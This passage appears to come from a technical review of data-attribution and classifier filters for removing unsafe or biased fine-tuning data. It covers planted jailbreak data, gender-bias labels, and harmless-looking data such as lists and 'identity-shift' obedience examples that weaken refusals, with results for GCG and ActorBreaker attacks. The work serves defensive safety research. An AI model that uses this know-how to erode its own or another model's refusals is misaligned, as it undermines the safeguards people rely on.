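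Some of the results are clearly due to chance. On Llama 3.1 8B and JailbreakBench, representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.980, which is possible only if at least 29 of its top 30 examples were unsafe. After those 30 were removed, the attack success rate rose from 60% to 74%, when it should have fallen or stayed about the same. The average grade also got worse, from 3.83 to 4.42, so the rise doesn't depend on the strict definition of success.

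The ToxicChat results for the same model are equally strange in the other direction. The model trained without any unsafe data had an attack success rate of 32%, yet filtering with WildGuard or LESS produced lower rates, even though each left at least 67 of the 97 unsafe examples in the data. Jiao and colleagues averaged five rounds of answers from each model, which reduces randomness from text generation but not from training. These results suggest that repeating the training could change a rate by ten points or more.

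JailbreakBench is especially unsuitable for comparing filters because its planted examples raised attack success by only 4 to 5.4 points. Even a perfect filter could lower attack success by only that much, and random variation could easily hide the change. XSTest-Response leaves more room for improvement, since models trained with and without the unsafe data differ by 12 to 24 points. Filtering can have a much clearer effect when the data strongly causes a behaviour. Goodfire, for example, reduced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 by 63%.

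LESS beat WildGuard in all nine comparisons. If the two filters were equally good and the comparisons independent, this would happen about once in 512 experiments. The comparisons are not fully independent, because the models were tested on the same prompts, but the result is probably not due to chance.

One possible cause is that the test prompts overlapped with the reference examples LESS used to choose what to remove. The attack success rates on ToxicChat and JailbreakBench are all multiples of 1/150, and those on XSTest-Response are all multiples of 1/50. These rates fit a test with 30, 30 and 10 prompts, respectively, and five answers to each. The reference sets contained exactly 30, 30 and 10 examples, and Jiao and colleagues do not describe a separate set of test prompts, so they may well have tested the models on the same requests.

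Such an overlap would favour LESS. Suppose the references include a request about forging a prescription and the training data contains harmful answers about prescriptions and burglary. LESS would tend to remove the prescription answers, and the retrained model would do better on the test request about prescriptions, though its answers about burglary might not have changed. WildGuard doesn't use the references, so the overlap wouldn't make it more likely to remove one kind of answer than the other. However, overlap can't fully explain LESS's results, because representation similarity used the same references and beat WildGuard in only five of the nine comparisons.

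The small number of prompts also makes the size of LESS's advantage uncertain. LESS had its largest leads over WildGuard on XSTest-Response, at 12 to 22 points, but if that test had ten prompts, these leads are only one or two prompts.

Jiao and colleagues also do not report results for removing 30 examples at random. This comparison matters because Rosser and Lee found that attribution was no better than random removal for most of the behaviours they studied. Random removal could easily produce an average improvement as large as WildGuard's 0.7 points.

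DABUF does not have the same overlap problem, since its references came from the training data and its test prompts were held out. Its comparison with Llama Guard is therefore the best evidence that the gap between detection and safety is not due only to chance or a favourable test. Both methods caught 57 of the 65 unsafe examples, so the number removed cannot explain the difference between 5% and 50%.

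Pan and colleagues attribute this to classifiers judging examples only by their meaning, not by how much each one affects training. Perhaps the eight unsafe examples that Llama Guard missed did more damage than the eight that DABUF missed. That would require a few examples to have a very large effect, but it is possible, since a model learns little from answers it would already give.

Alternatively, the important difference may be which safe examples each method removed. Pan and colleagues measured detection among the 100 highest-ranked examples. If both filters removed their top 100, each also removed 43 examples labeled as safe. Some of DABUF's 43 may have been ordinary conversations that encourage the model to comply with any request. Removing these counts as a mistake in the detection score but could make the model safer. Llama Guard's 43 could have included safety demonstrations whose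 removal made the model less safe, although in DATE-LM the classifiers rarely made that mistake and attribution often did.

The published results do not show which explanation is correct. To test them, researchers could retrain the model after removing only the 57 unsafe examples that each method found. If DABUF still produced a much safer model, its advantage would come from which harmful examples it caught. If the advantage disappeared, the supposed false alarms would be the more likely cause. Several training runs for each filter would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

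## Finding gender bias, and avoiding bias in the filter

A reader can recognise a planted jailbreak as harmful from that example alone, but can rarely recognise a biased label this way. Suppose a dataset contains biographies of 1,000 female and 1,000 male physicians, and mislabels 150 of the women and 5 of the men as nurses. Each wrong entry pairs an ordinary biography with an ordinary job title. The bias is the difference between the 15% and 0.5% error rates, which a moderation classifier cannot detect because it scores entries one at a time.

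Bias can also arise when every label is right. If 900 of a dataset's 1,000 surgeons are men, a model may still learn to use sex as a clue. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, separate biases that are visible in one sentence, such as explicit stereotypes, from those that exist only across a dataset, such as unequal representation. They measure the latter with

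DR = ½ Σ |sᵢ − 1/M|,

where sᵢ is group i's share of all the words that refer to any of the M groups. In their sample of web pages, news and Wikipedia, 592,243 words referred to men and 235,461 to women. The shares are 71.6% and 28.4%, so DR is 0.216. Equal shares would give 0, and a dataset that mentioned only one sex would give 0.5.

### The Bias in Bios experiment

Pan and colleagues tested their attribution method, DABUF, on gender bias. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to name a person's occupation, using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies with each person's sex and occupation. They added 150 biographies of women physicians, with the label changed to "nurse", to 10,000 ordinary pairs. The references were 50 biased outputs from the model itself.

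They measured the harm as a gender gap in the true positive rate. The true positive rate for an occupation is the share of people in it whose occupation the model names correctly, and the gap is the difference between the rates for men and women. If a model recognises 180 of 200 male physicians and 148 of 200 female ones, the rates are 0.90 and 0.74 and the gap is 0.16. The gap should always appear beside the rates, because a model that called every physician a nurse would have a gap of zero for physicians.

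DABUF reached an AUPRC of 0.474 on one model and 0.530 on the other. A baseline that used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, reached 0.089. A random ranking would score about 0.015, so the baseline did better than chance but still performed poorly.

The reason is probably that the label is only one word. A biography followed by "nurse" has nearly the same embedding as the same biography followed by "physician", but the gradient comes from the loss on the answer. Suppose these two titles are the only possible answers and the model gives "physician" probability p. The gradient with respect to the logits of "physician" and "nurse" is then (p, −p) if the label is "nurse" and (p − 1, 1 − p) if it is "physician". The table compares three training examples with a reference whose gradient is (0.8, −0.8).

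| Training example | p | Gradient | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Woman physician, labeled "nurse" | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | 1 | 1.28 |
| Real nurse, labeled "nurse" | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | 0.16 |
| Woman physician, labeled "physician" | 0.8 | (−0.2, 0.2) | −1 | −0.32 |

Both scores rank the correctly labeled physician last, which would be hard to do with an embedding. But at this layer, cosine similarity, which DABUF uses, cannot distinguish the mislabeled example from the real nurse. Only the rest of the gradient, which depends on the biography, can separate them. DABUF's false alarms therefore probably include many real nurses.

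### What removing 100 pairs achieved

Pan and colleagues removed the 100 highest-ranked pairs and trained again. About 60% of the 150 biased pairs planted in the data, or roughly 90, remained, so some 40 of the removed pairs were ordinary ones. A perfect ranking would still have left 50 biased pairs. If the planted pairs caused the whole gap, and the gap shrank in proportion to their number, it would have fallen by about 40%.

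| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after a 40% fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Gemma improved more than the simple calculation predicts, and Llama improved less. Llama's change is too small to count as evidence. In a test with 200 men and 200 women, as in the example above, the standard error of a single gap would be about 0.04.

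Filtering with the embedding baseline raised Llama's gap from 0.16 to 0.28. The filter may have removed correctly labeled biographies of women physicians, which closely resemble the references and whose correct labels help the model learn the right answer. Or training Llama on slightly different data may move the gap by about 0.1 regardless of which examples are removed, in which case even Gemma's improvement of 0.06 is within the noise. Repeated training runs would show which explanation is right.

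Deleting the 150 biographies is also wasteful, because they describe real women physicians and the model would have fewer examples of women in that job. Changing the labels back to "physician" would fix the error and keep the examples.

### The missing rivals

Pan and colleagues report in their abstract that DABUF has a 44.1% advantage in detecting gender bias, which is the difference between its score of 0.530 and the embedding baseline's 0.089. The comparison is only with that baseline because they ran no moderation classifier on the biographies.

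An ordinary moderation classifier would probably have failed. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on twelve datasets, three of which contain sentences linking gender with occupation. For each text, they gave the prompted model a written policy and ten similar labeled examples. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on other examples from the same datasets. The table gives F1 in per cent and lists the two parts of WinoBias separately.

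| Test set | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEC-Pro | 0.0 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| WinoBias, part 1 | 0.8 | 41.6 | 91.8 |
| WinoBias, part 2 | 0.8 | 49.6 | 99.0 |
| Winogender | 0.0 | 63.3 | 89.9 |

Llama Guard detected almost none of the biased text, though it did well on openly hateful text, with an F1 of 90.1% on HateXplain. This supports Pan and colleagues' criticism of fixed taxonomies, but not the claim that attribution is the only alternative, since a small model with suitable training data did very well, at least on sentences built like those it was trained on.

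Both alternatives raise too many false alarms. Across all twelve datasets, the prompted 70B model and DeBERTa each caught about 95% of biased texts, but they also flagged 56% and 23% of the unbiased ones, respectively. At those rates, if 150 biased pairs were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, precision would be 2.5% for the prompted model and 6% for DeBERTa. Precision on biographies might be higher, because many of the benchmark's unbiased texts mention a group in a way that is easy to mistake for bias, and most biographies do not.

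In the Bias in Bios experiment, a developer could also ask an LLM judge whether the job title fits the life described, since each planted label contradicts its own biography. This is an easier question than whether a text is biased. For example, a woman who operates twice a day is unlikely to be a nurse. At the 0.59 seconds per text that Majumdar and colleagues measured for the 70B model, checking all 10,150 pairs would take about 100 minutes. The judge would need no reference set or gradients, and it might well beat an AUPRC of 0.53. However, it would not help find the 900 male surgeons, because their labels are all correct.

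Nobody seems to have published a comparison of moderation classifiers and attribution-based selection for finding gender bias. The abstract of *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* claims gains on gender bias but does not name the detectors that the method beat on that task. The benchmark by Jiao and colleagues includes a "toxicity/bias filtering" task, but all three of its unsafe datasets concern toxic or jailbreak responses. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* mentions societal bias as a reason for tracing behaviour to data, and its tests include harmful content and backdoors.

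Two more studies trace other kinds of bias. *f-INE* (2025) plants 50 instructions per public figure in a small fine-tuning set to make the model speak badly of that person. In one, the answer lists two of Joe Biden's diplomatic initiatives and adds that critics consider them "more about optics than effective change". A moderation classifier would have no reason to flag that sentence, because it could appear in any newspaper. This makes it a fair test case for attribution, though it concerns individuals and not social groups. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looks for preference labels that reward long or flattering answers. It found the biased labels better with reference sets of concise or less flattering answers than with sets of the opposite kind or a mixture. A developer looking for gender bias would likewise do better with references that differ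 in how they treat men and women and in little else.

### Does removing stereotypes make a model fairer?

Görge and colleagues built a filter from LLM judges. A 7B model first marks sentences that may contain a stereotype. A 70B model then identifies features of the wording, such as whether the sentence generalises about a whole group, and a regression turns these features into a score from 0 to 1. On 134 sentences from their web sample, the filter's average F1 over the two classes was 72.0%, compared with 63.6% for Google's Perspective API and 53.8% for Llama Guard 3. The margin is somewhat inflated, because the filter's score cutoff, 0.69, was the one that worked best on those same sentences.

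The researchers then ran the whole procedure for gender. The filter removed 13,452 sentences, about 2.6% of those that mentioned either sex. To balance the rest, they swapped words such as "he" and "she" in about 80,000 sentences, which lowered DR from 0.216 to 0.080. By their own measures, the data became much less biased.

Models trained on the cleaned data were not consistently less biased. The Llama models fine-tuned on it did better than the original pretrained models on several bias tests. But Görge and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a similar amount of unfiltered text, and these improved too, so much of the gain came from fine-tuning itself. On RedditBias, where scores nearer zero are better, the 8B Llama model scored −1.16 after training on the unfiltered text and −1.41 after training on one version of the cleaned text.

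A simpler test showed a clearer but mixed effect. The models completed sentences about people in twenty occupations, half stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. Training on the cleaned data reduced the bias towards men in the male occupations but increased the bias towards women in the female ones. Deleting and rewriting sentences had raised the overall number of references to women, which apparently made the models more likely to mention women in every occupation. Pan and colleagues' 150 pairs all teach the same mistake, so removing them can in principle correct it. A stereotype that thousands of sentences express in different ways is harder for any filter to remove.

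### Whose text a filter removes

A filter can introduce a bias of its own if it removes more harmless text by or about some groups than others. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos, informal spelling and similar noise to model responses to 3,822 prompts that probe for stereotypes, then had four LLM judges assess the clean and noisy versions. Noise turned "neutral" verdicts into "biased" ones significantly more often than the reverse, both overall and for three of the four judges individually. A filter built on such a judge would discard more harmless writing by people who spell informally. The judges' sensitivity to noise varied about tenfold, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by testing several judges before choosing one.

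Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured whose mentions developers remove when they filter web text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used software to find people's names in the text and match them to Wikidata, a public database that records sex, birthplace and occupation. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. They use "post-colonial" to describe people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

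| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
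| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters screen for harmful content, and each removed the largest share of mentions from a group of women. The profanity-check classifier removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. The difference for Perspective is negligible, since 0.02% of 22,185 mentions is about four mentions.

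These filters change the make-up of the data less than the ratios suggest, because they remove so little. Women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and about 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list, which has the largest effect of the five. The last two filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, remove more mentions of men. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended, raises women's share to 24.7%. But it is a poor safety filter, because it kept 69% of the sentences that the other methods had flagged as harmful and only 55% of all sentences.

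The losses are concentrated in certain kinds of text. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common for Western women in the unfiltered data. For post-colonial women, "model" was similarly over-represented. The men whose mentions were removed had occupations close to those of men in the data as a whole. A developer who wants to exclude pornography will accept some of these losses. The HateBase list is harder to defend, because its most frequent matches included "blacks" and "married to", and it would remove a sentence that merely says whom someone married.

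The choice of classifier also determines which text is removed. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Removing everything that either one flags would combine their false positives.

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, so their figures don't cover people whom a text describes without naming, or who wrote the text. They also did not separate harmful sentences from harmless ones within each group, so a higher removal rate for women could reflect more abuse of women in the original text, more false alarms, or both. They did not train models on the filtered data, and their classifiers are older and simpler than Llama Guard or WildGuard.

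Newer detectors also have uneven error rates. Majumdar and colleagues compared how often each detector missed nine kinds of bias, such as bias about age, religion or nationality. For two small models prompted without examples, the miss rates differed by about 60 percentage points between the kinds they detected best and worst. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to about 20 points. The fine-tuned models still did much worse on texts that attacked people for two characteristics at once, such as gender and race, so a filter based on them would leave more of that abuse in the training data.

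Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on attribution, but there is reason to expect a similar fault. Attribution removes text that resembles the reference set, and 50 biased outputs about women physicians share a subject as well as a mistake. Each biased output could be paired with the correct answer for the same biography, and the similarity to the correct answer subtracted from the similarity to the biased one, as He and colleagues do with refusals. This should cancel much of the effect of the shared subject.

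Bias in Bios would make the test easy because it records each person's sex. The researchers would count the correctly labeled pairs that the filter removes and compare the removal rates for women and men in each occupation. Suppose a filter removed 30 of 400 correctly labeled pairs for women physicians and 3 of 600 for men. It would delete 7.5% of the women's pairs and 0.5% of the men's, leaving the retrained model fewer examples showing that women can be physicians.

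## Finding harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

Companies usually train a chat model to refuse dangerous requests before they let customers fine-tune it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of this training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular sets of everyday instructions and answers. Fraser and colleagues recount that both models then gave more harmful answers on average, although the data contained nothing harmful.

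Attribution is most likely to have a clear advantage over moderation classifiers on harmless-looking data that weakens refusals, because the text contains nothing for a classifier to flag.

### One hundred harmless examples

He et al. asked whether a small part of the data causes most of the loss of safety. They used keywords to remove harmful requests and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, ranked the remaining examples using the paired harmful and safe references, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the top 100. They then repeated this, ranking the examples by representation similarity instead. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that the models answered unsafely, averaged over five training runs.

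| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 chosen by representation similarity | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The original model answered none of the requests unsafely, and fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to 65.8%. The chosen Alpaca examples therefore did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. The last row is not directly comparable, because the researchers trained once on the whole dataset but five times, in smaller batches, on each set of 100. The examples chosen with Llama 2 also damaged other models. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the gradient-selected Alpaca examples produced a rate of 43.3%, compared with 25.9% for random examples.

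Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths problems. When the harmful references concerned illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca prompts asked for a list. When the references were hate speech, 32 of the top 100 were maths or unit conversions. Random samples of 100 list examples and 100 maths examples gave rates of 39.4% and 56.3%. The researchers also took ordinary random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, which raised the rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. The questions were unchanged and the answers differed mainly in layout, so the layout itself must have caused much of the increase.

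Later studies have confirmed that harmless data can weaken refusals, but have cast doubt on He and colleagues' gradient score as a way of ranking it. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly, and harmfulness rose in all four combinations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, divided the ranked examples into five levels of supposed risk, trained a model on 1,000 examples from each level, and repeated this for three models and two datasets. With the gradient score, attack success fell steadily from the riskiest level to the safest in only one of the six settings. In three of them, the "riskiest" examples produced a safer model than the "safest" ones. He and colleagues designed their score to pick out the worst 100 examples, and it may not order thousands of others reliably.

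### SafeTulu

The largest test of attribution on this problem is SafeTulu, which Reddy and colleagues released in October 2026. It is a filtered version of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data. They used SimpleLoRIF, their compressed gradient method, to score 939,343 training examples against 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, then removed the highest-scoring 20%, or about 188,000 examples. Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight processors, using a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

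They then fine-tuned three small models and one 8B model on the remaining data, with three random seeds each. For comparison, they trained on the full data, on the data with a random 20% removed, and on versions filtered by an LLM judge and by He and colleagues' score.

Two automated attacks tested the models on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which needs access to the model's parameters, adds a string of characters to each request and adjusts the string over 500 steps to make the model more likely to comply. ActorBreaker, which only needs to converse with the model, starts with innocent questions about people or objects connected with the harmful goal and works towards the goal over several turns. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

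| Attack | Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | Full Tülu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| GCG | Random removal | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| GCG | LLM judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| GCG | He and colleagues' score | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| GCG | SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |
| ActorBreaker | Full Tülu 3 | 43.0 | 42.7 | 47.0 | 41.7 |
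| ActorBreaker | Random removal | 41.7 | 43.3 | 46.0 | 43.7 |
| ActorBreaker | LLM judge | 39.7 | 41.7 | 45.7 | 43.3 |
| ActorBreaker | He and colleagues' score | 42.0 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 41.3 |
| ActorBreaker | SafeTulu | 36.3 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 37.7 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate in all eight comparisons. The "up to 22%" reduction in the paper's abstract is relative and refers to Qwen's fall from 47.7% to 37.0% under GCG. This 10.7-point drop is more than six times the standard error of the difference, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it. The improvements under ActorBreaker are smaller, at 3 to 7 points, and less certain. For Qwen, the rate after training on the full data has a standard error of 4.4 points. Even after filtering, about two in five ActorBreaker attacks succeeded.

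The filter reduced capability only slightly. Each cell below gives the score after training on the full data, followed by the score after training on SafeTulu. Higher scores are better except in the last row, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Test | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 19.8 → 22.4 | 15.3 → 15.8 | 14.4 → 13.6 | 29.3 → 31.6 |
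| IFEval (following instructions) | 37.2 → 46.1 | 43.8 → 43.4 | 38.0 → 38.0 | 66.9 → 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 52.6 → 58.1 | 33.4 → 32.6 | 35.2 → 36.7 | 68.5 → 67.5 |
| MATH 500 (harder maths) | 26.3 → 32.7 | 14.3 → 14.7 | 9.9 → 9.1 | 40.0 → 41.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 37.8 → 40.2 | 24.9 → 25.6 | 12.7 → 12.7 | 55.3 → 55.2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 24.1 → 27.1 | 19.3 → 19.8 | 22.6 → 23.0 | 45.1 → 45.9 |
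| OR-Bench (needless refusal) | 65.3 → 65.1 | 70.9 → 67.1 | 49.5 → 51.1 | 68.6 → 66.5 |

Qwen's large gains probably have nothing to do with safety filtering. Random removal raised its IFEval score almost as much, to 45.2, and the scores after training on the full data varied widely between seeds, so one bad run may have pulled down that average. The more important result is in the last row, where needless refusal hardly changed, so the models did not resist attacks simply by refusing more of everything.

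All six researchers list an affiliation with DatologyAI, a data-curation company that benefits if filtering data proves valuable. The company has released SafeTulu, so others can repeat the training.

### Whether the LLM judge was a fair rival

The judge, an 8B Qwen model, graded each example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), using a rubric strict enough to penalise financial advice without a disclaimer. But developers had already cleaned Tülu 3, so a judge that must remove 20% of it will have to remove harmless examples.

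The removal rates suggest that the judge removed very many of them. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven different parts of the data, including maths, programming, tables and scientific papers. Reddy and colleagues read these nearly equal rates as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that it gave nearly all of these examples a 0. The researchers broke ties at random, so once all the examples with higher grades had been removed, the rest of the 20% would have been chosen at random. If this random draw took about 15.4% of the examples graded 0, only about 5% of Tülu 3 had a grade above 0, and nearly three-quarters of what the judge removed was chosen at random.

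Results for other cutoffs fit this explanation. The table gives GCG success rates for Llama 3.2 1B.

| Share removed | LLM judge | Gradient filter |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At the 5% and 10% cutoffs, the two filters differ by 1.3 points, which is within the noise. The gap of almost 9 points appears only at 20%. If each filter uses its best cutoff, the gap is 4.7 points. The gradient filter's advantage is therefore that it can still rank examples that the judge scores the same, which a developer needs when filtering harmless-looking data.

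Reddy and colleagues did not test a moderation classifier such as WildGuard. One might have done better than this judge, because a continuous score produces few ties and a separate label for the response would keep refusals from being filtered out.

### What the gradient filter removed

The filter discarded 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two safety datasets within Tülu 3. One discarded example contains a one-line refusal of a request about illegal pornography. The filter kept a longer refusal that declines to help with dogfighting and suggests legal activities with dogs. Attribution had wrongly flagged refusals as harmful answers in the planted-jailbreak tests, and it may have done so again here. Keeping both safety datasets whole and filtering only the rest might make the models even safer. The tool released with SafeTulu lets users filter chosen subsets, so this would be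 easy to try.

To describe the other removed examples, Reddy and colleagues looked within each subset for words that were unusually common among the removed or the kept examples. They calculated how much more often the filter removed examples with a given feature than examples from that subset overall. They highlight failed program runs, simple programming tasks and arithmetic word problems, and suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying immediately.

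Multiplying their ratios by each subset's removal rate gives a less striking picture.

| Feature | Subset | Subset removal rate | Ratio | Removal rate with the feature |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python error message | NuminaMath | 7.9% | 1.71 | about 14% |
| "Write a Python function" | PersonaHub | 9.2% | 1.74 | about 16% |
| General talk about software design | CodeAlpaca | 17.3% | 1.75 | about 30% |
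| English | WildChat | 18.7% | 1.46 | about 27% |
| English | Aya | 11.7% | 1.73 | about 20% |

The filter removed 20% of Tülu 3 overall, so it was less likely to remove an example with a Python error than an average example. The programming results also differ between datasets. In PersonaHub, the filter was more likely to remove direct requests for code, but in CodeAlpaca it was more likely to keep answers with working code and remove general discussion.

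English examples may score highly because they share a language with the unsafe references, whether or not they weaken refusals. The researchers call all these patterns suggestive. They propose removing only the maths examples with Python errors, training again and checking whether attack success falls, but have not yet done so.

### GradShield

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model has a smaller dataset to check and no say over what is in it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, propose a filter for this situation that needs no unsafe answers as references. It starts from the observation that well-behaved models usually begin a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot", and that models whose refusals have broken down tend to begin with "Sure". For a harmful prompt, the method defines a safety score

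S = logit("I") − logit("Sure").

Training on an example z moves the parameters along −ηu(z), where η is the learning rate and u(z) is the gradient as the optimiser uses it. To first order, this lowers S by ηu(z)·∇S, so u(z)·∇S measures how much the example weakens refusals. Hu and colleagues show that the same measure approximates the effect of leaving the example out of the whole training run. Leaving it out changes the parameters in proportion to η, which changes the effect of each later step in proportion to η². The error over n steps is therefore of order nη², so the approximation holds only for short runs with small learning rates.

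In practice, one harmful prompt is enough to compute the score. Scores from single prompts correlated at 0.92 with the average score over nine other prompts.

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples, usually dialogue summaries, mixed with 100 damaging ones. The damaging examples were openly harmful answers, toxic conversations from a red-teaming dataset, or "identity-shift" examples, which teach the model to play an assistant that obeys every order. The table shows the share of 100 harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

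| Defence | Harmful answers | Toxic conversations | Identity shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Adding 100 safety demonstrations | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard came close to GradShield on answers whose text is openly harmful, but did far worse on identity shift, the column most relevant to this section. GradShield's 1% there is an average over five seeds and varied little between them, whereas Llama Guard's 53% had a standard deviation of 25 points. Scores on the summarisation task were almost the same for every defence.

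However, 100 examples that all teach obedience are much easier to find than whatever in Alpaca or Dolly weakens refusals. They form a distinct group in an otherwise uniform dataset and directly affect whether the model starts its reply with "I" or "Sure". Hu and colleagues did not test whether the score can find the lists and sums that weaken refusals in ordinary instruction data. Their filter also needs a safe model to start with, and it stopped working when they computed the scores with a model that had already trained on harmful data.

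### Scoring risk by the movement of parameters

Wang and colleagues tested their method on Alpaca and Dolly. They fine-tuned a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and recorded how its parameters moved, which they call the danger direction. They obtained a safety direction in the same way, using preference training on safety data. During fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples, the parameters of Qwen3-8B moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The average safety score fell slowly from about 5 to 4, then collapsed to below 1 even though the movement was slowing.

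The risk score of an example compares its own update with both directions:

risk(z) = Σₘ [cos(Δₘ(z), Dₘ) − cos(Δₘ(z), Sₘ)].

Here Δₘ(z) is the change that one training step on z makes to weight matrix m, and Dₘ and Sₘ are the parts of the danger and safety directions for that matrix. Using cosines keeps short answers from dominating the ranking, as in LESS. Short answers have large gradients because the first token and the end-of-text marker are hard to predict, and there are few other tokens to bring down the average loss.

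The type of training may partly explain the movement along the danger direction. Wang and colleagues derived that direction from supervised fine-tuning, the same procedure used for the harmless training, but derived the safety direction from preference training. Measuring movement along a third direction, derived from fine-tuning on other harmless data, would show how much of the movement is related to danger.

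The table gives attack success for Qwen3-8B after training on 1,000 Dolly examples from each of five risk levels.

| Ranking method | Riskiest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Safest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parameter-based risk score | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Reward model that reads the text | 60% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 3% | 29% | 39% | 22% | 16% |

Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, attack success fell steadily in 10 of 12 settings. This figure somewhat overstates the method's reliability, because the score depends on which training checkpoint supplies the gradients. In three settings, the researchers rejected their first choice of checkpoint because its scores did not predict the damage consistently. Someone filtering a new dataset would not know the damage in advance. The scores also carried over to larger models.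 Scores from Qwen3-8B separated examples that gave the 32B version an attack success rate of 29% from examples that gave it 2%.

The reward model, which judges safety from the text alone, did surprisingly well. Its average gap between the riskiest and safest levels was 43.8 points, compared with 49.9 for the risk score. A filter mainly needs to find the riskiest level, and a text-based method could often do that, so some of the damaging examples in Alpaca and Dolly may look less harmless than their reputation suggests. Wang and colleagues did not include a moderation classifier. They also trained only on each level separately, whereas a developer would remove the riskiest examples and train on the rest.

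### What the damaging examples have in common

Short answers do not explain why some harmless-looking data weakens refusals. When Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly by length, the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, led to an attack success rate of only 1.8%. Looking for unusual examples is not reliable either. A method that looks for outliers with large gradients found the riskier examples in some of their settings but ranked the safer ones as riskier in others.

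The evidence on maths data is mixed. He and colleagues found that it did more damage than lists, but SafeTulu's filter removed 8% to 19% of each of the three maths subsets, less than its average of 20%. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on all of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The share of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9% for an 8B Llama model and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for a 4B Qwen model.

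The novelty of the answers seems to matter. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Fine-tuning on these did much less damage to safety, and for Dolly the model was slightly safer after the first pass through the data.

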